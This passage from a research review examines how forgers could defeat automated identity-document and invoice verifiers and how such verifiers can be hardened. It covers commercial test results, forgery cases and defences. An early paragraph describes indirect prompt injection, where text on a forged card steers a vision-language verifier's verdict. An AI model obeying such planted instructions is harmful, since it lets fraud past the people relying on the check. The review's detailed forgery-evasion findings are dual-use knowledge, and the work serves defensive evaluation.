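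Controlling several answers at once was much harder, and on Donut the success rate was close to zero with only two chosen answers. This limits the attack, because an invoice fraud may need the model to output both a false amount and a false account number. Both models were also small and often wrong about unaltered invoices. On a text similarity scale of 0 to 100, Pix2Struct's answers scored 51 and Donut's 41. The researchers tested saved image files, so the alterations never had to work after being printed or photographed.

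An attacker could also put instructions to the model in the document, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. A vision-language verifier processes the operator's question and the text on the card together, with no firm barrier between them, so the instructions might influence its verdict. The attack would need neither gradients nor earlier queries, but a reviewer might notice the added text, especially on a card with little empty space.

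Pintore and colleagues mention but did not test a less visible version, in which the altered pixels make the first model output a hidden command that a second model then follows. Their success rates are for short answers such as "Unclear" and "Try later", so they cannot be used to estimate how often a hidden command would make a verifier accept a forged card.

### Erasing the traces of an edit

A forger can sometimes defeat a forgery detector with ordinary image processing. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Robustness Against Natural Corruptions in Document Tampering Localization*, studied a model that marks the altered pixels in a receipt. They tested it on 360 images, both clean and after gradient attacks, compression or transmission through the messaging app WeChat. The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) for the ordinary model and for one trained to resist such changes.

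| Image | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean file | 95.2 | 90.9 |
| After the strongest gradient attack | 4.7 | 53.2 |
| JPEG quality 95 | 56.9 | 87.3 |
| JPEG quality 75 | 4.3 | 82.4 |
| Sent through WeChat | 46.9 | 69.8 |

Saving the image at JPEG quality 75 did slightly more damage than the strongest gradient attack and required no knowledge of the model. The ordinary model relies on breaks in the fine patterns that cameras and earlier compression leave in an image, and new compression hides those breaks. Honest customers also send compressed files, so an operator cannot simply treat compression as a sign of fraud.

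The hardened model learned from images that the researchers had altered to make its internal features for tampered and authentic areas as similar as possible. It scored 4.3 points lower on clean files than it did without this training, but much higher on damaged ones. Training on one kind of damage was less reliable. A version trained on JPEG images of quality 95 scored 95.3 on those images, but only 36.4 at quality 75.

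Printing an edited image and capturing it again can hide the edit more thoroughly. Zhao, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Forgery Attack on Document Images*, tested this on commercial services. They trained neural networks to replace the text on a card while keeping its typeface and background. Other networks prepared the image for the colour shifts and dot patterns that printing introduces.

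Zhao and colleagues started from a scan of one Chinese identity card and made ten forgeries with personal details from their own research group. They printed and scanned each one, then uploaded it to services from Baidu, Tencent and Megvii that checked for editing and recapture. All ten passed all three services. Megvii's service returned probabilities for four categories:

| Category | Range over the ten forgeries |
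|---|---|
| Ordinary identity-card image | 91.3% to 99.6% |
| Edited image | 0% to 0.9% |
| Photocopy | 0% |
| Picture of a screen | 0% to 8.7% |

Every image showed a printed copy, but the photocopy score was zero each time. The services rejected none of the forgeries, so Zhao and colleagues did not need to revise any.

All ten forgeries passed, but they came from one card, one printer and one scanner, so they were not independent trials. If they had been, the result would support a pass rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence. The reported scores cover only recaptured forgeries, so readers cannot tell how much the printing and scanning contributed. The services may well have improved since 2021.

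Recapture is harder to detect with documents than with faces. A real face has depth that a photograph lacks, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, a genuine card and its printed copy are both flat. The verifier therefore has to rely on subtler differences in ink, dots and paper, which the better entrants in the identity-card contests found in many printed forgeries. Since recapture adds these differences while removing other evidence of forgery, it helps the forger only if the verifier is worse at detecting what it adds than what it removes.

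### Face morphs after printing and scanning

Passport photographs provide the clearest measurement of what printing erases. A face morph blends two people's faces so that a face-recognition system may match either person to the result. If a passport office accepts the morph, it issues a genuine passport that both people can use. The document verifier would be right to accept that passport, so the morph has to be detected during the application. Some countries still accept printed photographs, which the passport office then scans.

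In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) tested eight morph detectors on images before and after this step. The detectors had been trained only on digital images. They printed 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs from six morphing programs, then scanned them at 300 and 600 dots per inch. The table shows equal error rates for four of the detectors and the mean for all eight, using the scans at 600 dots per inch.

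| Detector | Digital images | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ | 1.06% | 7.27% |
| OrthoMAD | 8.70% | 32.78% |
| Inception-MAD | 9.66% | 31.25% |
| FD-MAD | 5.10% | 77.51% |
| Mean of all eight | 11.00% | 41.85% |

FD-MAD had the second-lowest error rate on digital images and the highest after printing. Its equal error rate on printed images was above 50%, which means that it tended to rank morphs as more genuine than real photographs. FD-MAD analyses an image's frequencies, and printing adds strong regular patterns. SelfMAD++, which learned from simulated morphing artefacts, held up best, but its error rate still rose almost sevenfold.

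Scanning at a lower resolution made almost no difference to the mean, which was 41.72% at 300 dots per inch. A second scanner gave means of 39% to 40%. The type of morph mattered more. The mean error rate rose from 0.70% to 25.90% for morphs from the program FaceMorpher, and from 5.78% to 60.73% for those from MorDIFF, which uses a diffusion model.

Printing did not make the morphs less useful to an attacker. Four face-recognition systems accepted at least 93% of the morph comparisons after printing, at a threshold where the systems wrongly match 1% of pairs of different people. These systems rely on the broad shape of a face, which survives printing better than fine artefacts do.

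Paulo and colleagues used only one printer, and they did not retrain the detectors on printed images, which might recover much of the loss. They also printed both the genuine photographs and the morphs, so recognising a print did not help a detector tell them apart. In an identity check, however, when a forger recaptures a card, the extra printing is evidence of forgery.

### Perturbations that have to survive the printer

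Printing can also erase an attacker's own fine alterations. Ferreira and Barni (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Printer Source Attribution Classifiers in the Physical Domain*, measured both effects on a network that identifies which of 12 printers produced a page. The network examines the ten most detailed patches of a scanned page and takes a majority vote.

The first attack only involved scanning a printed page and printing it again. In all three versions, the network failed more than 70% of the time to identify the last printer, even when both prints came from the same printer. The second print mixed its own artefacts with those of the first. After Ferreira and Barni retrained the network with 200 reprinted images, it resisted simple reprinting, and its accuracy on normal pages rose from 95.83% to 97.08%.

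The researchers then attacked the retrained network with white-box access. Two standard gradient attacks fooled it on every patch while the altered images remained digital files. Printing and scanning the images removed most of the attacks' effect, and the network's error rate was then below 10%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first counts patches and the second counts pages after the vote.

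An attacker can prepare for the printer by simulating it. This method is called expectation over transformation. Applied to a document verifier, it would look for a small change *δ* that maximises the average score

E[*s*(*t*(*x* + *δ*))]

where *x* is the forged image and *t* is a random distortion, such as a change of brightness or added noise. A change that works only on one exact arrangement of pixels gets a low average, so the search favours changes that survive many distortions. Ferreira and Barni averaged over 100 simulated versions of each image and raised the error rate after printing to 39%. They think that inaccurate simulation of the printer prevented a higher rate.

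That result required full access to the network, and the researchers used a flatbed scanner, which keeps the angle and lighting fixed, unlike a phone camera. A forger without the model or a good surrogate would have to print and photograph every query. At two minutes each, the 10,372 queries of the average high-confidence cheque attack would take about 14 days of uninterrupted work. If the forger could submit image files through an upload form, no printing or photographing would be needed.

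### Signatures and patterns made to resist copying

Some verifiers check one feature of a document, such as a handwritten signature. In *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) attacked systems that compare a signature with earlier specimens. They used four datasets with signatures from 350 people in total. For each person under attack, they trained a classifier on five of that person's genuine signatures and five signatures from each of the other people.

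Hafemann and colleagues distinguished two attacks. In the first, a forger starts with a practised forgery, or with someone else's genuine signature, and alters the image until the system attributes it to the account holder. In the second, an account holder alters their own signature so that the system rejects it, and later denies having signed. They found the second attack easy even for an attacker without the trained classifier, who can collect other signatures by the same person and train a surrogate classifier on them. This finding helps someone who wants to disown a cheque, but not a forger, who needs the system to accept a signature.

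Some of the systems had no useful gradient, because they record only whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours. For these, the researchers used attacks that need only scores or verdicts. They also tested a defence that deletes everything except the pen strokes, which removes any alterations around them. This suits signatures, which are ink on a plain background, but on an identity card it would delete the line patterns and printing texture that a verifier needs to examine.

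Copy-detection patterns are supposed to make forgery physically difficult. A manufacturer prints a fine pattern of black and white cells on a product's packaging. Scanning and reprinting the pattern blurs some cells, so a copy should differ from the stored original more than a first print does. Manufacturers have assumed that nobody can copy the pattern accurately enough to pass as genuine when each cell is as small as the printer can produce.

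Chaban, Taran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns*, challenged that assumption with patterns from two industrial printers. Under certain printing conditions, the simple measures used to authenticate the patterns could not reliably tell copies made with machine learning from originals, though a better detector might. The attack improves the copy itself, so limiting queries to the detector would not necessarily stop it.

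### Holograms in motion

If a verifier requires the applicant to tilt the card on video, the forger has to reproduce the hologram's changes over time. For *Verification of Dynamic Holographic Behavior in Identity Documents* (2025), Pouliquen, Chazalon and colleagues made 1,200 videos of forged specimens to test how well software checks these changes. The team came from the identity-verification company IDnow and the engineering school EPITA.

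In 550 of the forgery videos, the card was an ordinary print or laminated copy, sometimes filmed under changing light. In another 200, someone swapped during filming between two or three prints, each with a different view of the hologram. In the remaining 450, the card had real holographic material on it, either a generic film or a handmade imitation of the correct design.

Two older detectors, which looked only for the kind of variation that any hologram produces, caught 2% and 3% of the forgeries with real holographic material. A general classifier caught 52% of those forgeries and 90% of the swapped prints. Its detection rate for the swapped prints fell to 17% once the researchers removed the unchanging background from each video, so it had probably relied on printing traces or quirks of the dataset to detect them.

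The team's method, HoloVerif, also removes the background and keeps only bright, strongly coloured areas that change. A network then classifies whether each frame shows the correct hologram, and the method accepts the video if enough frames do. HoloVerif caught 61% of the forgeries with holographic material, but only 28% of the swapped prints. Each swapped print showed a plausible view of the hologram, and HoloVerif did not check the order of the views.

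The team's follow-up, *Temporal Modeling of Optically Variable Devices in Identity Documents* (2026), therefore examined the transitions between frames. It introduced two methods, both trained only on genuine videos. HoloVerif-Span learned to distinguish short genuine clips from clips with repeated, shuffled or frozen frames, and from areas without the right hologram. Masked Sequence Modeling (MSM) learned to reconstruct a clip's frame information after most of it was hidden. A real hologram's changes are predictable from the surrounding frames, so a poor reconstruction suggests a forgery. MSM also measures how much the frames differ, because a static copy is also easy to reconstruct.

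The table shows the share of videos that each method rejected. For the two new methods, the team chose the threshold to reject about 5% of genuine videos in a separate set. HoloVerif's results differ from the earlier ones partly because the team had adjusted how HoloVerif was trained.

| Method | Genuine videos | Older static copies | New static copies | Swapped prints | Real holographic material |
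|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDV-Holo detector | 15.1% | 85.0% | 72.4% | 19.5% | 3.1% |
| WSL detector | 4.7% | 96.3% | 79.3% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| HoloVerif | 5.8% | 97.3% | 92.5% | 35.0% | 68.9% |
| MSM | 7.4% | 83.3% | 73.6% | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| HoloVerif-Span | 5.4% | 35.3% | 85.1% | 81.5% | 94.4% |

HoloVerif-Span caught most of the difficult forgeries but missed almost two-thirds of the older static copies, which the simplest detector usually caught. Pouliquen and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of detector. A forger would then need a card whose hologram changes and does so in the right order.

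The gap between HoloVerif-Span's results on old and new static copies suggests a problem with the test. All the genuine videos came from the older dataset, and the team could not film more because it had no original holographic layers. A method could therefore score well on the new forgeries by detecting differences in filming conditions. The team warns that training on these genuine videos may make a method sensitive to how that dataset was filmed. All the cards also had the same hologram design, so performance on other designs is unknown.

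The forgers in these tests used their general knowledge of detectors, and nobody revised a card after seeing a verdict on it. Video also makes feedback harder to use, because the tilt and lighting vary between attempts. But the team assumed that the camera channel was secure. In an injection attack, a forger could submit a synthetic video, which needs no physical hologram.

### Which results concern authenticity

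The experiments differ in what the system had to judge, whether the attacker used information from a model, and whether the image had to pass through a printer, scanner or camera before reaching the system.

| Experiment | What the system judged | Information from a model | Printing or physical capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balkanski and colleagues | Amount on a cheque | Scores | No |
| Pintore and colleagues | Answers about an invoice | White-box access | No |
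| Shao and colleagues, gradient attacks | Which pixels someone altered | White-box access | No |
| Hafemann and colleagues | Whose signature it was | White-box access or surrogate | No |
| Ferreira and Barni, gradient attacks | Which printer made a page | White-box access | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whether a card image was edited or recaptured | None | Yes |
| Paulo and colleagues | Whether a face was a morph | None | Yes |
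| Pouliquen and colleagues | Whether a hologram was genuine | None | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues tested commercial identity-card services that judge authenticity, and the services accepted forgeries made without any feedback. The hologram tests also concern authenticity directly, although they used research software and specimen documents. These results show that particular forgeries can pass, but they don't measure how much a forger gains from a verifier's answers.

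The score-guided attack on commercial document software targeted a system that reads documents rather than one that authenticates them, so we can only infer that a similar attack would work on an identity-card verifier. The inference is strongest for services that accept uploaded files and return scores. Document verifiers also use the same kinds of neural network as the systems in these attacks, and the attack on Tencent's face-forgery detector, described in the previous section, showed that an attacker can use verdicts alone to guide a search against a commercial real-or-fake model.

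The evidence that these attacks work against live capture is weaker. Only Ferreira and Barni tested gradient-based alterations on printed documents. They had full access to the model and used a fixed scanner, but their best attack still failed on most pages. A forger with a handful of verdicts and a hand-held phone would know far less about the model and have far less control over the capture. The recapture experiment is more relevant to that forger because it required a convincing print and no queries.

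## Commercial products under test and in recorded fraud

Companies rarely publish how often forgeries get past their verifiers. The best public figures come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tested seven commercial document-validation products in 2025 as part of its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Evidence about actual fraud comes mostly from criminal cases, official warnings and the press. This evidence covers how criminals make and sell false documents better than it covers how they find out which ones will pass.

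### Seven products, two error rates

The Maryland Test Facility, which ran the rally for DHS, identified products by number instead of company name in its results. DHS set a threshold that an effective product should meet for each error rate, and a stricter goal. Microblink (2026) gives the threshold as 10%, the same as NIST's ceiling. Microblink has since identified itself as the maker of product 6, and Incode as the maker of product 5, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

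| Product | Genuine documents rejected | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Microblink) | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| 5 (Incode) | 0.6% | 13.79% |
| 3 | Above 10% | Just under 5.7% |
| 4 | Above 97% | Above 10% |
| One other product | Within 10% | Above 10% |
| Two other products | Above 10% | Above 10% |

Some of these entries follow from counts that Biometric Update reported. Four products missed the threshold for false rejections, five missed it for false acceptances, and only product 6 met both.

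Product 4 accepted fewer than 3% of the genuine documents but more than 10% of the forgeries. If 1% of a bank's submissions were forgeries, a document that this product accepted would be over three times as likely to be forged as one picked at random, so the bank would do better to ignore the verdict. A fault in how the product processed the test images might explain this result more easily than weak forgery detection would, but the cause is not public.

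Incode's product rejected only six in 1,000 genuine documents but accepted about one in seven forgeries. A stricter setting might have met both limits, since Incode's model had an equal error rate of 6.36% in the 2025 identity-card contest, though that contest used different cards. A bank that kept the tested setting would favor convenience over security, perhaps without knowing it.

Document validation was the weakest of the three technologies in the rally, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Face matching did best, followed by liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. Ten of the 16 face-matching products met every threshold, compared with one of the seven document products.

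### Which licences and whose forgeries

Published accounts disagree about the documents in the test. Biometric Update's article on the results says Maryland and California issued them. Microblink describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC. Its webinar notice, *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), gives the number of states as 24, probably counting Washington DC. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* mentions that the face-matching part of the rally used Maryland licences, so the Biometric Update article may have mixed up the two parts.

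The number of states matters because a forger can choose which state's licence to imitate. Suppose a product accepted 0.5% of forged licences from each of 23 states and 9.6% from a twenty-fourth. With equal numbers of forgeries from each state, its overall rate would be 0.88%, the same as Microblink's. A forger who knew to imitate the twenty-fourth state's licence would succeed more than ten times as often as the average. Nothing indicates that Microblink's product has such a weakness, but the average does not rule it out. If the test documents came from only two states, the result would be even weaker evidence about the others.

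The forgeries came through a collaboration with the forensic laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations, part of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The laboratory's library holds over 332,000 genuine, counterfeit and altered documents and related reference materials, according to ICE's *Forty Years of Forensically Speaking*. Its staff know what criminals produce, so these forgeries were probably more realistic than the mock-ups in most academic datasets. Microblink reports that the organisers had thousands of forgeries and checked all test materials under several kinds of light.

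*Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes how the products judged smartphone images of the genuine and counterfeit cards, while DHS measured the errors independently of the vendors. Nobody changed a card in response to a rejection, so the error rates apply to forgers who do not adapt their cards to a product's decisions.

The face-matching test gives some idea of how much an attacker can gain by impersonating someone of similar age, sex and race. When the organisers compared people who were similar in these ways, the median product made about 11 times as many false matches as it did with random pairs. An impostor can choose such a person from a photograph alone, without any response from the system. The document test did not compare ordinary forgeries with ones selected for a particular product.

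DHS has since extended its tests to AI-generated documents and deepfakes, according to a September article by Kimery (2026), *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. The 2025 error rates predate this change, so they are a poor guide to how the same products would handle the output of current image generators.

### The results that DHS withheld

An earlier DHS program, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, tested 12 document products on 1,000 genuine cards and 1,000 fakes. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that performance varied with the issuing state and the phone. DHS recommended products with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted that figure. DHS did not release the detailed results.

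Arun Vemury, who directs the biometric and identity technology centre at DHS, called the error rates for fake documents "quite large". DHS withheld the details to avoid helping criminals, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025). Publishing rates by product and state would help forgers choose where to start, but withholding them also left banks and agencies unable to tell which products to avoid.

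DHS published an analysis of complete systems, each combining document validation, face matching and liveness detection. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that among 3,024 combinations, the median one accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC is a contractor that sells this kind of testing, so it has a reason to emphasise failures, but Vemury's account was similar. He said that only 5% of the combinations accepted at least 90% of genuine users.

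Moderate error rates at each stage can produce such a low total. If three stages each passed 77% of genuine applicants, and their errors were independent, only 46% would pass all three. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) describes a separate study of five commercial products for the General Services Administration, the US agency that runs Login.gov. One product by itself rejected over half of the real people who presented their own documents.

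A service that turns away so many honest people will be used to failed applications, which makes a forger's failures less noticeable.

### How vendors describe their results

Incode's result of 13.79% missed both the programme's goal and the looser threshold, although its blog says its document verification caught fraudulent submissions at the rates the goals required. The blog also describes the document track as a test of deepfakes and injection attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, which describe a test of genuine and counterfeit cards, and with the later expansion to deepfakes.

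Microblink's figures match those in the press, but its description of them as near-perfect fraud detection is generous, since the product still accepted almost nine forgeries in 1,000. According to the webinar notice, nearly half of the products did no better than chance. If a product guesses at random, its false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to 100%, however often it guesses "genuine". Product 4's rates add up to more than 107%, so the claim is true of that product. Readers cannot check it for the rest without exact figures for the three unnamed products in the last two rows of the table.

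Claims about savings deserve even more caution. Haywood Talcove, head of government business at the identity-check vendor LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told a congressional subcommittee in 2025 that governments at all levels could save $1 trillion a year through identity verification and related controls. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has estimated annual fraud losses from all causes at up to $521 billion. Nextgov/FCW reports that LexisNexis gave no details of how Talcove reached the figures.

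### Video identification in Germany

In Germany, customers can prove their identity in a video call. An agent asks them to tilt their identity card, inspects its security features and compares the photograph with the face on the screen. In August 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, announced that the security researcher Martin Tschirsich had deceived six of these services with open-source software and a small amount of red watercolour paint.

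Tschirsich combined parts of genuine documents in live video, so the agents inspected a card that did not exist. He also used the method to access one person's electronic patient record, including prescriptions and diagnoses, with that person's consent.

The demonstration mainly tested trained people, so it provides no error rate for a learned verifier. But it does expose a weakness in relying on video of a hologram, because footage of a genuine card contains a genuine hologram that changes correctly as the card moves. The hologram detectors in the previous section therefore depend on a secure camera channel.

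Gematik, the agency responsible for Germany's digital health network, told health insurers to stop using video identification. It said it would consider allowing the method again only if providers proved they were no longer vulnerable. Germany's financial regulator continued to accept video identification for bank accounts. The two authorities were judging much the same technology, but Gematik was protecting medical records, which cannot be made private again after a leak, whereas a bank can sometimes recover stolen money.

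One method worked at all six services, so a criminal who had developed it against one could have used it against the other five.

### OnlyFake

Yuriy Nazarenko started by editing passport scans in Photoshop at his grandfather's apartment in Ukraine. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, draws on interviews with Nazarenko and his lawyer, court records and earlier reporting. Nazarenko changed portraits and machine-readable zones and copied the distinctive details of each country's passport. He sometimes worked for more than 12 hours at a time, and one high-quality document could take a week.

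Templates made the work faster but left much to do by hand. Nazarenko then built a website, OnlyFake, that automatically put a customer's chosen details into a document, and added generative AI when it became widely available. The site sold scans of passports and driving licences, as well as images that looked like phone photographs of a document lying on a sofa, carpet or desk.

These photographs were useful because many services ask for a picture of a physical card. Although no card existed, a customer could upload the file to any service that did not require live capture.

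According to the US Justice Department, OnlyFake charged $15 per document, sold more than 10,000 documents and took in more than $1 million. At $15 each, 10,000 documents would bring in only $150,000, and reaching $1 million would require about 67,000 sales. Either OnlyFake sold far more than 10,000 documents or some customers paid more than $15. Cox reports that buyers could generate hundreds or thousands of documents at a time.

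In February 2024, 404 Media reported that its journalist had used an image of a British passport from the site OnlyFake to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. A single success does not establish a pass rate, and OKX may have changed its check since. But the test showed that a customer with no skill in forgery could buy an image that a commercial service would accept.

Nazarenko later pleaded guilty in New York and spent a year in prison, then a period in US immigration detention. By November 2026 he was 28, free and living in Asia. He told Cox that North Koreans posing as IT workers had used the service, and that it had grown faster than his understanding of the consequences. Official sources support the guilty plea and the sales figures, but the details of his working methods come mainly from his own recollection, and a convicted seller may well exaggerate his skill.

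The improvement that Nazarenko describes came from close study of real documents and from automation. A week's work on one passport, at 12 hours a day, comes to 84 hours, or about 30 seconds per document when spread over 10,000 sales. A template therefore makes it worthwhile to work on small details that a forger working on a single application might neglect.

### Fraud discovered on a second look

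Li and colleagues (2026) searched 20,448 Canadian identity documents and found 276 cases of fraud, or 1.35% of the documents, which is close to the 1% assumed in the earlier examples of base rates. Existing detectors had missed 222 of these cases, about four in five.

The 80% that the detectors missed is far above the false acceptance rates of the best products in the DHS test, but the rates have different denominators. DHS knew which of its documents were forgeries before the test began. The Canadian study's total includes only forgeries that the detectors or the researchers found, so the true share missed could be higher.

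The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) likewise said in November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Many reports concerned false identity documents that criminals had used to get past identity checks. Banks often discovered these documents when they re-examined existing customers' files. FinCEN's warning signs included a customer who used a third-party webcam program during a live check and groups of similar accounts that seemed to act together.

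The FBI also warned in 2024 that criminals were using generative AI to alter or fabricate documents such as driving licences. According to Das and colleagues, Americans made more than 22,000 complaints of AI-related cybercrime in 2025, the latest year with official figures, with losses of over $800 million. These figures can't be used to estimate how many forged documents passed a verifier, because the category covers far more than documents, including scams with cloned voices, and victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

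Larger fraud totals are no more specific. Das and colleagues cite $27 billion in US identity fraud in 2024, with 18 million victims, and more than $35 billion a year worldwide from synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details into a person who does not exist. Much of this fraud needs no forged image, because criminals can use stolen passwords, card numbers or genuine documents instead. The survey also mentions a poll by Forrester and Experian in which 69% of organisations in India considered their identity checks inadequate against AI-generated documents. The poll measured opinion rather than how well the checks performed, and Experian sells identity checks.

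Missing checks contributed a good deal to even the most expensive fraud episode in the US record. According to the Government Accountability Office, criminals took up to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, and identity fraud was a major contributor. Congress at first required no documents from applicants to one new programme, so they could commit fraud without deceiving a verifier.

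### Probing, retrying and sharing what works

Someone who is merely retrying sends the same card again, or a new photograph of it, and hopes for a different result. A clear record of probing would contain a series of related forgeries, the verdict on each, and later changes that make sense only given the earlier verdicts.

No such series appears in the cases described here. Most of the evidence suggests that people sell or copy a forgery that already works. Nacha's *The Fake Document Economy*, the notice for a talk at a US payments-industry event, describes online markets that openly advertise licences, passports, bank statements and utility bills designed to get past identity checks. Lavermicocca and colleagues note that an under-age customer could reuse an adult's document or submit a fake found online. The customer can do either without learning anything about the verifier.

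Clear evidence of retrying is also scarce. The coordinated accounts in FinCEN's warning could come from one person trying again under different names, several customers of the same seller, or a forger probing the verifier. The surviving accounts show only the successful attempts, so to distinguish these possibilities a bank would also need the rejected images, the order of all submissions, and the links between applicants.

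Buyers and sellers could, however, slowly find templates that pass, even if nobody plans the search. If buyers complain about a template that fails and recommend one that passes, the seller will drop the first and make more of the second. OnlyFake's 10,000 sales could have produced thousands of verdicts, more than the 1,752 queries that HopSkipJump typically needed in one of the laboratory tests. But the seller would have learned far less from each verdict than from a laboratory query, because the verdicts came from many services, the documents differed in dozens of ways at once, and buyers had no obligation to report back. A seller can learn from such feedback which template sells, but gets only vague guidance on which detail to change.

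The German demonstration comes closer to a deliberate attack on verification. Tschirsich designed a method to defeat a known kind of check and then showed that it worked at six providers. The public evidence does not show that the providers' refusals guided the method's development, so the demonstration is better evidence of expert preparation than of probing.

### Why probing would seldom leave a record

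A forger who probes successfully gets an approved account, which the bank counts as a genuine customer. The failed attempts are hard to distinguish from other rejections. In the earlier example of 100,000 submissions, the better verifier rejected 3,920 documents, most of them genuine. Another 100 rejections from a forger's search would raise that total by 2.6%. If the forger spread them over ten banks of the same size, rejections at each bank would rise by about 0.3%.

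Applicants also abandon the process for ordinary reasons, such as a poor camera or lack of time. Vemury told Nextgov/FCW that it is hard to tell whether an incomplete application came from an attacker or from someone who just gave up. He also said people tend to assume a rejection means the system caught a fraudster. A bank that makes this assumption will count a forger's early failures as successes for the verifier and have no reason to look for a pattern in them.

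The vendor may also not know when a forgery finally succeeds. According to Vemury, vendors often rely on their customers to tell them how much fraud got through. A bank may take months to discover that an account is false, and may then write off the loss as an unpaid loan. Even if the bank re-examines the accepted document, it has to connect it with rejected applications under other names, and it may already have deleted the images from those applications to comply with privacy rules.

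The public sector has a similar gap. US agencies report improper payments but have no way to record identity problems as the root cause, so the Government Accountability Office could not estimate how much those problems cost agencies. An agency that does not record whether a false identity caused a loss is even less likely to record how the forger got the identity accepted.

Criminal cases reveal little about how forgers get past verifiers. Prosecutors in the OnlyFake case could prove the crime from the sale of false documents, without reconstructing how any customer had fooled a particular verifier. A company that discovers that a forger has successfully probed its verifier may keep quiet to protect its reputation and, like DHS, to avoid helping criminals. A forger who experiments on a licensed copy of the software or on a surrogate model sends the real service only the finished image, so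 the service has no record of the experiments.

The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that probing is rare. A stronger reason to doubt that it is common is that most forgers have had little need for it. Five of the seven products in the DHS test accepted more than 10% of forgeries that nobody had adapted to them. If a forger's cards were like those in the test and their outcomes were independent, it would take about seven attempts on average to get a card past Incode's product and about 114 to get one past Microblink's. A forger therefore has much more to gain from studying each rejection by Microblink's product than by Incode's, where they can simply buy a few more cards.

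## Experiments on making a verifier harder to probe

Researchers have tried to make a verifier's rejections less useful to forgers by training networks on altered images, dividing the evidence among several networks, giving less exact answers and remembering past queries. They tested most of these defences on everyday photographs. Das and colleagues found 53 publications on the security of identity documents, but their search terms did not include adversarial examples or queries, so their survey cannot show how often researchers have tried such defences on identity cards. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) concludes that defences in face verification partly protect against particular attacks but remain vulnerable to others.

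### Training on altered images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights *θ* to minimise its average loss *ℓ*, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each training image:

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *ℓ*(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct verdict, *f_θ* is the network and *δ* is an alteration no larger than *ε*. For each image, the developer uses gradient steps to search for the alteration that raises the loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The developer repeats both steps throughout training.

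The objective covers only images within *ε* of a training image. If *ε* is 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 levels, even a harmless one-pixel sideways shift of black text on a white card falls outside the set, because it changes some values by 255 levels. A forgery with another portrait, a new template or the texture of a different printer also falls outside. The training may help with such images, but the objective doesn't require it to.

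Protection is also incomplete inside the set. In the D4 experiments on AI-generated pictures of bedrooms, Hooda and colleagues gave each attack 50,000 queries and a fixed limit on the total change to a picture. The table shows how often four label-only attacks succeeded. SurFree searches random directions without estimating a gradient, and QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that searches fewer directions. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks unaltered fakes above real images, and a perfect score is 100%.

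| Detector | Average precision | SurFree | QEBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Three networks, adversarial training | 100% | 91% | 97% | 23% | 19% |
| One network on all frequencies, adversarial training | 98% | 93% | 53% | 11% | 6% |
| D4, four networks with separate frequencies | 93% | 28% | 2% | 3% | 8% |

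Adversarial training appears to have stopped most HopSkipJump and Boundary attacks, although the first two rows also differ in network type. It hardly affected SurFree, so it does little to hinder an attacker who can choose the method.

In their 2019 study of stateful detection, Chen and colleagues tested a variant of adversarial training that takes its altered images from other networks. Two untargeted attacks prepared on a separate network fooled the ordinary classifier 59% and 74% of the time, but the retrained one only 16% and 14% of the time. The error rate on unaltered images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. If a bank had a false rejection rate of 3% and it rose in the same proportion, the bank would turn away about 5,600 of 99,000 genuine customers instead of 2,970. The retrained classifier was also still vulnerable to the Boundary Attack, which relies on repeated queries and succeeded 95%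 of the time.

Forgery detectors have the same problem. *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization* (2025) reports that leading networks for marking tampered regions are highly susceptible to existing attacks. *ForensicsSAM* (2025) adds a second network to detect adversarial noise. For changes of up to 8 levels, this detector recognised altered images with an average accuracy above 99.8% under four attack methods, although it had been trained on only one of them. All four were general methods for misleading the main network, so the result does not cover a forger who also tries to fool the noise detector.

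In the closest experiment on documents, Shao and colleagues hardened a receipt detector against gradient attacks, with a small loss of accuracy on clean files. *ADCD-Net* (2025) improved the detection of edited documents by an average of 20.79% across five types of distortion. But distortions such as compression and blur don't depend on what the verifier accepts, whereas an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage.

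### Dividing the evidence among networks

Hooda and colleagues ranked the frequencies by how much an attacker could gain from changing them, then assigned them in turn to D4's four networks so that no network was much weaker than the rest. They also trained each network adversarially.

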